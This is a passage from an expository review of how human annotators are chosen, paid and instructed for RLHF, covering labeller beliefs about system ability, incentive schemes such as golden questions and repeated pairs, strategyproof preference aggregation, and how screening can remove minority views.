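Regret compares a path with perfect behaviour, but a labeller may not expect perfect behaviour from the system she is helping to train. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car choosing between a short road along a cliff and a longer, safer one. A labeller who trusts the car to drive perfectly will prefer the short road, while one who expects it to swerve will prefer the long one.

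They propose replacing the value of each position under perfect driving with its value under the driving that the labeller expects. In the earlier example, suppose B ends beside a cliff, at a position worth 49 to a perfect driver but only 40 to a clumsy one. A's final position is worth 45 to a perfect driver and 44 to a clumsy one. A labeller who expects clumsy driving counts A as 1 + 44 = 45 and B as −1 + 40 = 39, so she chooses A. A labeller who wants the same things but expects perfect driving chooses B.

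Dandekar and colleagues tested whether such beliefs affect labels by showing people pairs of videos from a driving simulator. In each pair, both cars drove legally along the same route, but one saved time, for example by overtaking, and the other was more cautious. Before labelling 15 pairs, one group watched the car drive well, a second watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no such video. The researchers recruited 259 people, of whom 146 passed the attention checks, and analysed 46 from each group.

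People who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The difference was small. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had seen the crash would be more cautious about 65% of the time, ignoring ties. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video, so we can't tell from this experiment whether untrained labellers normally expect too much or too little of the car.

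The analysis included only answers that people gave with extremely high confidence. Dandekar and colleagues justify this as a way to remove careless answers, but it may also have removed answers from people who found the choice difficult for good reasons.

It is also uncertain whether the videos worked by changing beliefs about the car. Before labelling, people who had watched a video wrote down which skills the car should learn, and OpenAI's GPT-4 model rated the safety concerns in their answers. Those who had seen the crash expressed more concern. But a crash can make people think about danger in general, which could lead them both to write about safety and to prefer slower driving. A crash involving a car they knew they weren't helping to train would have been a useful comparison.

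If beliefs do affect labels, an annotator may under-report how good a behaviour was to teach what she considers a better lesson. She might admire the overtaking in the video but vote against it because she doubts that the trained car could do it safely. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite a similar finding by Treiman and colleagues that people often change their answers when they believe the answers will train an AI, and sometimes override their own judgement to teach the AI a norm they approve of.

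### Whether accurate beliefs help

Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling labellers about the system's known limitations, or showing them examples of its current behaviour and updating those examples during training. The examples should be representative, because a developer who hid the system's failures could steer the labels. Their experiment shows that a video can influence labels, but it didn't test whether accurate information improves the labels.

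They tested that with simulated labellers instead. For a simple case with noiseless labels, they proved that a mistake about the system's abilities that misjudges one action by δ can lower the trained system's expected return by up to δ / (1 − γ), where γ is how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. If γ is 0.9, the loss could be ten times δ. This is a worst case, so they also trained an agent on a small grid with a goal and two cliffs. They made the agent act at random a fixed share of the time and varied the share that the simulated labeller assumed. The table shows the trained agent's average return.

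| Actual random share | Labeller assumes 0% | Assumes 10% | Assumes 30% | Assumes 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 3.49 | 1.71 | 3.47 |
| 10% | 3.11 | 1.47 | −0.88 | −0.32 |
| 30% | −4.07 | −4.92 | −3.70 | −4.14 |
| 50% | −8.45 | −10.91 | −8.18 | −7.36 |

Labellers with accurate beliefs about the agent did best in three of the four rows. In the fourth, where 10% of actions were random, a labeller who wrongly expected the agent to be perfect did better than one with accurate beliefs. The largest losses came from underestimating a perfect agent. Warning annotators about a system's weaknesses could therefore do harm if it made them too pessimistic.

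### From grid worlds to text

Partial return and regret mostly agree when an annotator compares two single chatbot responses. Each response counts as one move, both start from the same prompt, and if the conversation then ends, no further reward can follow either one. In the earlier example, if A had ended the game after earning 1 point and B had ended it after losing 1 point, both rules would have favoured A. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues accept that most RLHF for language models involves single-step decisions of this kind, and expect their methods to be more useful for longer tasks.

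The disagreement can return when a conversation continues. Suppose a user asks how to treat a rash. One response recommends an ointment, and the other asks how long he has had the rash. An annotator may prefer the ointment response if she judges only what she has read so far, but the follow-up question if she thinks about where the conversation is heading. Either choice would be an honest answer to "Which response is better?", and if she were asked about "immediate outcomes", she might well choose the ointment.

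A developer who misinterprets such labels may still get good results. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, note that developers of chatbots such as ChatGPT learn a reward from multi-turn conversations and then use it as if each response stood alone. This ignores everything that happens after the response if people judge by partial return. But if they judge by regret, their labels already reflect what happens later, and choosing the highest-scoring response each time is correct. Knox and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why standard methods work well despite assuming the wrong rule.

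Training people to label text would be harder than training them on the van game. In the game, a labeller can add up coins and road costs, and a researcher can tell her whether her total is right. Nobody has a comparable way to score half a conversation, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues acknowledge that even partial return may be difficult to understand when people compare language models' answers. They suggest rewording the question in such cases. In their experiments, rewording had one clear effect in the intended direction, a ten-point difference between two groups of nine people, none of whom were labelling text.

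## Paying annotators to report truthfully

A buyer who misstates her value under the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak (BDM) mechanism risks overpaying or missing a bargain. An annotator on a flat fee earns the same whichever response she marks as better, and she usually has no use for either response. The fee therefore gives her no incentive to lie or to read carefully.

*Incentive-Tuning* (2026) reviews how participants were paid in 88 studies of people making decisions with AI. Participants in one study received a flat $2.50, those in another received a bonus of £0.50 for each correct answer, and those in a third received a bonus of $0.25 just for completing the survey. Only the £0.50 bonus depended on how well people did. Developers can't easily copy it, because a preference label usually has no correct answer to check it against.

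An annotator's labels can mislead a developer because she doesn't read the responses, because she lies to push the chatbot towards her own tastes, or because she honestly reports an opinion that she would change if she knew more. A payment rule that fixes one of these problems can leave the others unsolved or make them worse.

### Paying for effort

Economists use the term "principal–agent problem" when someone pays for work they can't fully observe. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues apply the idea to a company and an annotator. The annotator decides what share of pairs, η, to judge carefully, which takes effort, and chooses at random for the rest. The company wants careful labels but can't see η, so it has to base her pay on something it can check.

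A company could ask an expert to label some of the pairs an annotator has labeled and count how often the two agree. Suppose that on a typical pair, careful annotators and experts each choose response A 80% of the time. A careful annotator then agrees with the expert on 68% of pairs, one who flips a coin on 50%, and one who is careful on four pairs out of five and flips a coin on the rest on about 64%. Detecting such small differences takes many labels. Liu and colleagues calculate that for three of the four datasets they examined, a company would have to inspect 100 to 500 labels per annotator, even if the inspector knew how often people in general preferred each response. They point out that a company able to afford this much expert time could hire the experts as annotators instead.

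Paying for agreement with an expert also gives annotators a reason to misreport. If an annotator prefers a blunt answer and knows the expert prefers a polite one, she earns more by marking the polite one.

Liu and colleagues propose showing each annotator some pairs twice and checking whether her answers match. The expected share of matches is

½ + η(1 − δ)/2,

where δ reflects how unstable a careful annotator's answers are. She changes her answer with probability δ/2. In their main simulations δ is 0.02, so a fully careful annotator repeats herself 99% of the time. Repeated pairs then generally work better than expert checks, especially on pairs that divide people almost evenly.

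That value of δ looks optimistic. In the small repeat experiment with personalised ChatGPT answers, people gave the same answer after three days only 68% of the time. If all of them had been careful, δ would be 0.64, and we would learn no more about effort from repeating pairs than from using the expert in the example above. Some may have been careless, so the true δ is probably lower. Liu and colleagues report that their conclusions hold for a broader range of δ, but they don't measure δ in real annotators.

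A more basic problem is that careless annotators don't always answer at random. An annotator who always marks the longer response will match her earlier answers perfectly without reading either response. An annotator who always marks the response she likes less will also match her earlier answers. Paying for consistency can reward effort, but it doesn't pay honest annotators more than those who lie consistently.

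### When effort is worth the money

Suppose that an annotator labels 100 pairs, and that judging them all carefully instead of guessing costs her effort she values at $5. On a flat fee, she does best by guessing. Now suppose that the company repeats some pairs and pays a bonus of B multiplied by the share of her answers that match. If she guesses, she expects B/2. Care raises this by B(1 − δ)/2, so it is worth her while if

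B(1 − δ)/2 > $5.

| How often a careful annotator repeats her answer | B | Expected bonus if she guesses | Expected bonus if she is careful | Gain from care | Worth $5 of effort? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | $12 | $6.00 | $11.88 | $5.88 | Yes |
| 68% | $12 | $6.00 | $8.16 | $2.16 | No |
| 68% | $28 | $14.00 | $19.04 | $5.04 | Yes, just |

A company can lower the base pay to offset a larger bonus, but few people would accept a job with negative base pay. If the annotator needs to expect $15 in total before she accepts the job, the base pay is about $3 in the top row and minus $4 in the bottom one, meaning she would have to pay $4 to start work. When answers are unstable, the company either pays more than the work would otherwise cost or tolerates guessing.

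This example also assumes that she cares only about her average earnings. Liu and colleagues assume that annotators dislike risk, so a company has to pay them extra when luck affects the bonus. Checking more labels reduces the role of luck, and so reduces the company's loss compared with what it would achieve if it could see effort directly. If the bonus rises steadily with the share of checks passed, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of checks. If the company instead pays a single bonus for reaching a threshold, the loss shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n). Quadrupling the number of checks cuts the loss to about a quarter with the rising bonus but only to about half with the threshold bonus.

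The threshold does worse because annotators adjust their effort to it. An annotator who expects to clear it comfortably can save effort on a few more pairs and still probably collect the bonus, so she ends up close to the threshold, where luck matters most. Both results hold as n grows large, so a company can't use them to decide which rule is better with ten checks.

### Questions with known answers

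The same four researchers and Zhongze Cai tested a different check on people in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025). They mixed pairs with known answers in with the ordinary ones and paid annotators a bonus for getting them right. They argue that these golden questions should have clear answers, so that a wrong answer suggests carelessness rather than unusual taste, and should look like the other questions, so that annotators can't make an effort only on those with known answers.

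They find such questions cheaply by picking the pairs on which an existing reward model is most certain. In most of the six datasets they tried, the model's choice matched the existing label for over 90% of the pairs in its most certain tenth.

They then recruited 90 people on Prolific, each of whom judged which of two responses was safer in nine pairs. Two of the pairs were check questions, and everyone received £1, plus £0.50 if they answered both correctly. For 45 people, these were golden questions. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with an added instruction to select a particular response, a common attention check in surveys. The remaining seven pairs also had fairly clear answers, so the researchers could use them to measure accuracy.

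| Type of check | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, people who passed | Accuracy, people who failed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Explicit instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Liu and colleagues conclude that golden questions distinguish good annotators better and suggest that these questions also influence behaviour more. The evidence for the first claim is weak, because with 45 people in each group and seven pairs per person, a four-point difference between the gaps could easily be due to chance. The experiment can't support the second claim. Both groups could earn the same bonus and nobody worked for a flat fee, so we don't know whether the bonus made anyone more careful.

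The bonus would have given annotators some reason to be careful. Someone who guesses gets both golden questions right a quarter of the time, so she expects 12.5p, while a careful annotator expects nearly 50p. Reading all nine pairs properly is worthwhile if she values the extra effort at less than about 37p. But a person who can spot the golden questions needs to read only those two pairs to earn the bonus. Liu and colleagues recommend using between a few dozen and a hundred golden questions, partly because earlier research showed that annotators can attack a system that relies on too few.

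The trial also asked people which response was safer, not which they preferred. In matters of taste, a golden question would penalise anyone who sincerely disagreed with the majority. Restricting golden questions to obvious cases avoids most of this problem, but an annotator who skims may get the obvious cases right and still miss a subtle error in a harder pair.

### Labellers who try to steer the chatbot

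An annotator who works hard may still lie about her preferences to influence how the chatbot turns out. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem theoretically. A training method is strategyproof if no annotator can get a chatbot she likes better by misreporting her preferences. The second-price auction is strategyproof in the same sense.

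One of their examples has two labellers, here called Ann and Beth. Ann cares only about detail, and Beth only about friendliness. Answer A scores 0.5 for both, while answer B scores 0.75 for detail and 0 for friendliness. The company estimates each labeller's reward for each answer separately and picks the answer with the higher total reward.

| | Ann's reported reward for A | Ann's reported reward for B | Total for A | Total for B | Answer chosen |
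|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann is honest | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 0.75 | A |
| Ann pretends to dislike friendliness | 0 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.75 | B |

Ann's lie gets her an answer she values at 0.75 instead of 0.5, and leaves Beth with nothing. Ann reports the right order but overstates how strongly she prefers B. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an honest Ann would choose B over A 56% of the time, and to tell this lie she must choose it 68% of the time. By this definition of honesty, a labeller misreports if she picks her favourite answer more often than the model predicts.

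Steering can do much more damage than this. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, under one existing method, a single labeller can in the worst case reduce the group's average benefit almost to zero by pretending to care strongly about a trait that nobody cares about. They show that a second method, which aims to protect the worst-off labeller, isn't strategyproof either.

Making the method strategyproof can also make the chatbot worse. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k labellers, any strategyproof method can do k times worse than the best chatbot for the group. Their proof builds on a classic voting theorem, under which a strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed person or choose between two fixed options. Following one person works very badly if everyone else wants the opposite. With the roughly 40 contractors who worked on InstructGPT, a strategyproof method could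 guarantee no more than about a fortieth of the possible benefit. This is a worst case, and actual results could be better because real labellers agree about many things.

### Medians, charges and random choice

To get around this limit, Kleine Buening and colleagues add assumptions and replace averages with medians. Their method estimates how much weight each labeller gives each trait, takes the median for each trait, and chooses a chatbot cautiously to allow for errors in the estimates.

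Suppose three labellers give friendliness weights of 0, 0.6 and 1. The average is 0.53 and the median is 0.6. If the labeller who gave 0 claims a weight of −5 instead, the average falls to −1.13, but the median is still 0.6. She can move the median only by claiming a weight above 0.6, which would move it further from her true weight of 0.

The median protects the group only if the company can adjust each trait independently. If A and B are the only possible answers, Ann and Beth's company can't do this, because the more detailed answer is less friendly. The method also assumes that rewards are a weighted sum of known traits, and that each labeller judges a wide enough range of responses.

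Even then, the method is only approximately strategyproof. The most a labeller can gain by lying is roughly proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of traits and n is the number of labels she gives, so quadrupling her labels halves the limit. The shortfall from the best chatbot is at most about

√(d/k) + k√(d/n),

leaving out constants and a factor for how well the labels cover the possible responses. More labellers shrink the left-hand term but increase the right-hand one. If the company doubles the number of labellers, each has to provide four times as many labels to keep the right-hand term from growing.

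Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid payments because they consider them often impractical. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) does use them. It adapts the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which extends the second-price auction to group decisions by charging people for the losses their reports impose on others. Ann's lie makes Beth worse off by 0.5 and Ann better off by only 0.25, so a charge of 0.5 would leave Ann worse off than if she had told the truth. But a company would have to put a monetary value on Ann's interest in the chatbot and then charge her, even though it had hired her.

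*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) examines other strategyproof rules, including random dictatorship, which picks one participant at random and follows her preferences. Participants have no reason to lie, because a participant's report matters only if she is picked, and then it alone decides the outcome. As in the BDM mechanism, participants can safely be honest because they can't influence the random draw.

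It is uncertain how many paid annotators try to steer a chatbot. A contractor who provides a small share of the labels and may never use the product has little to gain. But Treiman and colleagues found that people often change their answers when they believe the answers will train an AI, so money isn't the only motive that matters.

### Effort and honesty together

A company could try to avoid using experts and golden questions by paying annotators when they agree with each other. Suppose two annotators each earn $1 whenever their labels match. If both read carefully and report honestly, they might match on 68% of pairs. If both always mark the longer response, they match every time without having to read. The bonus would then reward a bias toward longer responses, which can reverse a reward model's rankings.

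Economists have designed more sophisticated versions of this idea, known as peer prediction. Camara and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, all of these have equilibria in which people don't tell the truth, because no individual gains by being honest if everyone else follows a certain dishonest pattern.

In *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan combine effort and truthfulness in one model of pairwise labelling. They list three properties a good payment rule should have, including that uninformed reporting should not be an equilibrium. They propose a framework, Acyclic Peer Agreement, but say only that they "hope to prove" it can satisfy all three.

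### Paying people to find out what they think

Honest and reasonably attentive people can still mislead a planner if they share gaps in their knowledge. Camara and colleagues give an example in which the BDM mechanism does worse than a guess. Suppose a new product is worth $1 to half of all consumers and nothing to the rest. Everyone sees a free demonstration. With probability one half, it impresses only the people who would benefit, and otherwise it impresses everyone. Nobody can tell which kind they have seen, and finding out for certain what the product is worth to them costs more than $1.

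Someone who isn't impressed knows that the product is worthless to her and bids nothing. Someone who is impressed calculates a two-thirds chance that she would benefit, and honestly bids 67 cents. If the demonstration impressed everybody, the average bid is 67 cents, and if it impressed only the people who would benefit, the average is about 33 cents. The true average value is 50 cents in both cases, so the planner would have done better to ignore the bids. Recruiting more people wouldn't help, because they all make the same mistake. A fluent but wrong answer could fool a whole group of annotators in a similar way.

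Camara and colleagues propose asking each person, before bidding, to predict the average bid of the other participants, and paying a larger bonus the closer the prediction is. This gives people a reason to investigate whatever might be pushing everyone's bids up or down. When the bonus is large enough, they keep investigating until their remaining errors are uncorrelated, and uncorrelated errors cancel out in a large group.

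The guarantee applies only to the average value of a product. Camara and colleagues prove that no mechanism can give the same guarantee for some other quantities, such as how many people would buy at a given price. Even for the average, the group may settle into an unhelpful equilibrium, although the estimate will then be no worse than one based on the consumers' initial shared beliefs. If the planner doesn't know how much effort it takes people to investigate, the bonuses must also grow without limit as the group gets larger.

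Camara and colleagues describe a similar scheme for votes, in which people predict the margin between two options and then choose one. Annotators could likewise predict what share of their colleagues would choose response A and then label the pair. But annotators typically receive only payments, whereas voters are affected by which option wins, just as BDM buyers take home the mug. Camara and colleagues say that they would face known impossibility results if they used only payments and didn't also offer people the product.

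A developer could give annotators a stake in the outcome by selling them access to a chatbot at a random price. Karim's participants bid for access in this way, but only hypothetically. Even a real sale would measure how much annotators value a whole chatbot, not how they rank two of its answers.

### Whether annotators would respond as intended

All these proposals assume that people work out what a rule rewards and act on it, but many participants in valuation experiments did not. In the Osaka auctions, most bids were untruthful even after the experimenter advised people to bid honestly.

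A bonus for golden questions is much easier to understand. An annotator only has to know that correct answers earn money, while a bidder has to see why a lower bid can't get her a lower price. The median method is harder to understand than the bonus, because annotators have to accept that exaggerating won't help them. The Osaka results suggest that simply telling them so would persuade some but leave many unconvinced.

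Misunderstanding may also protect a company whose method can be manipulated. To profit from her lie, Ann has to know roughly what Beth wants and how the company combines their labels. A labeller who can't work out how to bid in a second-price auction may not work that out either. But people do find simple manipulations. When winners in Osaka paid their own bids, most people bid below their true values, and exaggerating one's preferences seems about as obvious.

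Small bonuses may not have much effect even when people understand them. In Drichoutis and colleagues' experiment, paying sellers had no detectable effect on their accuracy. But a moderate pricing error cost those sellers only a few cents on average, while a single wrong answer on Prolific cost the whole £0.50. Whether this steeper penalty makes annotators read more carefully is still unknown. A trial could find out by randomly assigning people to a flat fee or a bonus and comparing their accuracy on pairs that don't affect their pay.

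The other proposals have even less evidence from annotators. Liu and colleagues tested repeated pairs on existing datasets and in simulations. These tests can show how well the check would detect guessing, but not whether people would guess less. Kleine Buening and colleagues support the median method only with proofs, and Camara and colleagues do the same for betting.

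## Choosing and instructing annotators

Before training annotators or paying them for accuracy, a developer has to decide what makes a label correct. She can ask annotators which response they prefer, or ask them to apply a written standard even if they disagree with it.

### One pair, two correct labels

Suppose a user asks in Chinese how to repot an orchid. Response A is in English and very thorough, while Response B is in Chinese and slightly less thorough. An annotator who reads both languages would rate A five out of five for helpfulness and B four. If the developer wants the annotator's own preference, she should mark A as preferred.

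Now suppose she is following the guidelines published with *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), NVIDIA's dataset of over 40,000 comparisons. Under them, an English answer to a Chinese question loses two points for clarity. Its helpfulness score falls accordingly, so A drops to three and she should mark B.

If the guidelines call for B and an annotator marks A because she prefers it, she has made a mistake that training could correct. If the developer asked for her own preference, A is the honest label, and teaching her to mark B would make her report less honest. A written standard gives the developer a known correct answer, like the $2 printed on a card. Without one, an instructor can teach her how the scale works and remind her to read both responses to the end, but can't teach her which response to mark.

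*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. They can extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider, provide evidence about facts or a community's views, or exercise authority on the public's behalf. The table gives Coyne's main recommendations for each role.

| Annotators' role | Whom to choose | What to ask | How to check the labels |
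|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgement | People who judge as the designers would | Which response fits company policy better | Agreement with the designers or with each other |
| Provide evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Whether a claim is true, given what they know | Agreement with each other |
| Provide evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know those views well | Whether most people would find a response offensive | Not by agreement, since communities disagree |
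| Exercise authority for the public | A random, representative sample | Whether the system should be able to give this response | Not by agreement, since people may vote differently |

An annotator's own preference can be evidence of what a community wants or a vote on how the chatbot should behave. Whether annotators resemble the community matters for both uses, but much less when they are applying the developer's standard instead of giving their own preferences.

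Many instructions leave it unclear whose view annotators should give. OpenAI told its InstructGPT labellers to make sure that responses were helpful, truthful and harmless. Coyne points out that a labeller could read this as a request to apply company policy, her own view or the community's. He suggests that this confusion may partly explain why annotators often disagree, which is plausible but untested. Lambert lists as an open question whether annotators follow their instructions or their own values.

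Clear instructions don't guarantee agreement. For *BabelSafe* (2026), a set of safety tests in several languages, annotators read a specific safety rule and said whether a text broke it. Their individual answers matched the dataset's labels 88.1% of the time for simple requests but only 72.6% for chatbots' responses. Some of the mismatches may be errors in the labels, which a language model produced.

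A standard can also be explicit but hard to apply. *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (2025) paid Mechanical Turk workers one cent per comparison to choose the response that better fit a preference written as the vector (0.7071, 0.7071), which weights helpfulness and verbosity equally.

### How early developers chose their labellers

OpenAI's early projects relied on the researchers' own judgement. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the researchers explained the task to the labelling company Scale AI with written instructions and about 100 comparisons they had labelled themselves. They warned that if the same people label the training data and evaluate the model, the evaluation shows only that the model satisfies those people.

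For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues tested whether candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked responses as the researchers did. They also scored candidates' answers to sensitive prompts and asked which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge. They used soft cutoffs of 75% for agreement and six out of seven for the written answers. Successful candidates went through onboarding and could ask about difficult cases in a shared chat room.

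All 19 labellers who answered a later survey said the instructions had made their task clear. But labellers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so people who find instructions clear can still apply them differently.

The standard also changed during the project. Labellers had to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but in the final evaluations they had to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in most cases. A labeller who followed her instructions perfectly could therefore have marked a helpful but slightly inaccurate response as better in the training data and worse in the final evaluations.

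A 75% cutoff is demanding when the researchers disagree among themselves. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that researchers comparing summaries agreed with each other 73% of the time, so a typical researcher graded against a colleague's answers would have fallen just short of the cutoff. Agreement rose to about 95% on comparisons that the researchers had discussed. They may have pointed out details that others had missed, or simply persuaded each other to agree.

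According to *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), Anthropic's researchers recruited the most prolific workers in 2022 and did not filter them by agreement. They mostly let workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant.

It is hard to tell what the leading developers do now. Chalkidis examined the documentation for six model families, up to GPT-5 and Claude 4, and found few details about how developers select and train annotators. OpenAI gave no further information on this after InstructGPT. Recent evidence therefore comes mostly from researchers who build public datasets and tests.

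### Recent tests, guidelines and training

Some dataset builders require candidate annotators to match experts' choices. For *HPSv3* (2025), a dataset of preferences between AI-generated images, candidates had to match professional artists on at least 16 of 20 pairs. Someone who guesses has a 0.6% chance of passing, while someone who agrees with the artists 80% of the time has a 63% chance. The artists agreed with each other only 80% of the time, which suggests that many of them could have failed too.

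Some researchers recruit specialists. Wang and colleagues used over 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions. Those judging science questions needed a relevant degree, and those judging code needed experience as software engineers. For an earlier dataset in the same series, candidates had to complete a training course and pass preliminary assignments. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) offered experts $250 an hour to judge answers to questions in mathematics and other subjects.

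*Multimodal RewardBench* also told annotators to focus on major errors and omissions, to increase agreement. This is sensible if only major errors matter. But annotators who object to many small mistakes can no longer say so, so agreement can rise without any change in their preferences.

Annotators can disagree often even when their guidelines are long. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) reports on five tasks for professional annotators with at least two years' experience. At least four annotators chose the same label for only 44.8% of items on the task with the longest guidelines (about 27,500 characters), compared with 89.9% on the task with the shortest (about 3,900). The task with the longest guidelines also had by far the longest texts, so it was probably harder to begin with.

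Several teams train annotators in rounds. For *When Reviews Disagree* (2026), annotators looked for contradictions between peer reviews of scientific papers. Each annotator worked through 25 pairs of reviews alone, and then the researchers clarified the guidelines and gave individual feedback. From the third round on, most annotators matched the experts on at least 70% of the contradictions the experts had found.

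Some projects have a procedure for settling disagreements between annotators. The 29 professional annotators who worked on *Cheems* (2025), a project on Chinese reward models, had to reach agreement using the guidelines "rather than personal judgment", and serious disputes could go as high as the algorithm's developers. For *OSReward* (2026), three computer science students independently judged each recording of an AI agent using a computer and wrote down their reasons, and experienced researchers then settled disagreements. Relying on a senior researcher makes sense for judging whether an agent completed a task, but not for deciding which of two jokes is better, because the researcher's choice is just another personal preference.

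Training may also affect how strongly annotators express their preferences. Wang and colleagues used a scale from −3 to 3 on which annotators could call a response slightly better, better or much better. Annotators from Scale AI most often chose "better", while those from another company, Translated, more often chose "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have taught its annotators, deliberately or not, to give stronger judgements. If so, either company's annotators could be misreporting the strength of their preferences. But Translated's annotators judged different prompts, in other languages, and the responses they compared may have differed less.

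### Experts and crowds

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared experts with ordinary crowd workers on 10,461 pairs of responses, each judged by two experts and two crowd workers. On 2,885 of these pairs, the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowd workers. The experts' label differed from the crowd workers' on 23.6% of those 2,885 pairs, and the two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of them.

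This could happen even if expertise made no difference. Suppose each expert and crowd worker has an 80% chance of choosing response A, and nobody calls a tie. Both groups would be unanimous on 46% of pairs, and they would pick opposite winners on 11% of those. So the 9.2% may reflect ordinary inconsistency rather than different preferences. The experts were certainly inconsistent, since any two disagreed about half the time.

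Jha also found that three AI judges agreed with the crowd's majority label 4 to 7 percentage points more often than with the experts'. This could be because experts value different things or because their labels were noisier.

The six chatbots in the dataset ranked the same whichever group was chosen. Jha calculates a 28% chance that at least one chatbot would have changed place, rising to 86% with ten chatbots. Jha suspects that reward models are more sensitive than rankings because they learn from individual pairs, but didn't test this. If the differences between the groups are mostly random, they would mainly shrink the gaps between a reward model's scores.

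Crowds can come close to an expert when the question is well defined. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), crowd workers labelled hate speech on German TikTok, and an expert relabelled 120 items without seeing their answers. The expert matched the crowd's majority label on 88.3% of items, and on 96.3% of those where the crowd was unanimous. After correction for chance, the expert's average agreement with individual workers was 0.65, compared with 0.47 among the workers themselves. The study used only one expert, so we can't tell how much another would have differed.

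Screening didn't obviously make InstructGPT's labellers agree with each other more often. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group from the same companies without a screening test, and its members agreed 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened labellers. The groups may have judged different responses, so this doesn't show that screening reduced agreement.

Ouyang and colleagues also split their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models correctly predicted 69.6% of the new group's preferences, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on. The small drop suggests that the models mostly learned preferences that the labellers shared. But the researchers had screened all five groups, so the experiment didn't measure how well the models would predict the preferences of people who failed the screening test.

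Expert labels may produce better reward models. Models that Wang and colleagues trained on expert-labelled data scored 82.4% on one test of reward models and 73.7% on another, around 10 points above the previous best. But the dataset was also large and varied, and they filtered its labels heavily, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from using experts.

### How screening can remove a minority view

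Testing whether applicants agree with the researchers removes people who guess, but it can also remove careful people with different tastes. Suppose 100 people apply. Sixty usually prefer concise answers, as the researchers do, 25 usually prefer detailed ones, and 15 guess. The test could reject the 25 who prefer detail along with the 15 who guess.

The researchers give applicants a test of 20 pairs of responses, with a pass mark of 15. In 12 pairs, one response is clearly better, and careful applicants choose it 95% of the time. In the other eight, one response is concise and the other detailed. Applicants who like concise answers choose the concise response 80% of the time, and those who like detail choose the concise response 20% of the time.

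The table shows roughly who would pass this test, and who would pass if all 20 pairs had a clearly better response. It also shows how the successful applicants would label new pairs whose responses differ in detail, and the reward gap a Bradley–Terry model would learn from those labels.

| Test | Prefer concise | Prefer detail | Guess | Share choosing the concise answer | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
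| None | 60 | 25 | 15 | 61% | 0.43 |
| Agreement with researchers | 59 | 3 | 0 | 77% | 1.21 |
| Clear pairs only | 60 | 25 | 0 | 62% | 0.50 |

Both tests remove the guessers, but the test of agreement also removes 22 of the 25 people who prefer detail. The reward model then learns a gap more than twice as large as it would from all the careful applicants. The gap is larger because the researchers excluded most of the people who disagree with them, not because anyone misreported a preference.

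Developers can also lose minority views when they filter annotators' judgements. Wang and colleagues collected three to five judgements per pair and averaged the three that were closest together. Suppose five annotators give −2, −2, 1, 2 and 2, where a negative number favours the first response. The average of all five is 0.2, which rounds to a tie, and Wang and colleagues exclude ties when they train reward models. But the three closest judgements are 1, 2 and 2, whose average rounds to 2, so the pair goes into training with the second response marked as "better". Wang and colleagues report agreement of 0.89 in their final data and acknowledge that this filtering contributed to it.

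The *HPSv3* team imposed no fixed standard on annotators who had passed the entry test, because taste is subjective. But they trained their model only on pairs where confidence in the annotators' choice exceeded 95%, which probably excluded many pairs on which people's tastes differed.

### Screening or a broad sample

The best argument for screening is that only specialists can see some errors. If a program contains a subtle security flaw, a thousand people who can't read code won't find it, and they may all prefer the version with the friendlier explanation. Screening also keeps the group small. Ouyang and colleagues say they kept their team to about 40 annotators partly to make communicating with them easier.

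If annotators are meant to apply the developer's standard, it is reasonable to remove those who don't. In the example above, the 25 who prefer detail would be making mistakes if the guidelines called for concise answers. Coyne argues that concerns about representation are misplaced in this case because the annotators only stand in for the designers.

If the developer wants to know what users prefer, it shouldn't screen annotators by how often they agree with its own judgments, because this favours people who share its preferences. The InstructGPT labellers also weren't a cross-section of users. Of the 19 who gave their details, about three-quarters were under 35, and the largest national groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi.

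To estimate what a population prefers, a developer needs a sample that resembles it, which Coyne calls representative. To find out how a response might harm people, the developer may need a sample that over-represents small groups, because their members can notice harms that others miss. Coyne calls this kind of sample diverse.

Recruiting a broad sample does little good if the developer then takes a majority vote. In the example, people who prefer detail make up 29% of careful applicants but would lose almost every vote about length. When the aim is to learn a community's views, Coyne therefore recommends recording the percentage of annotators who chose each response.

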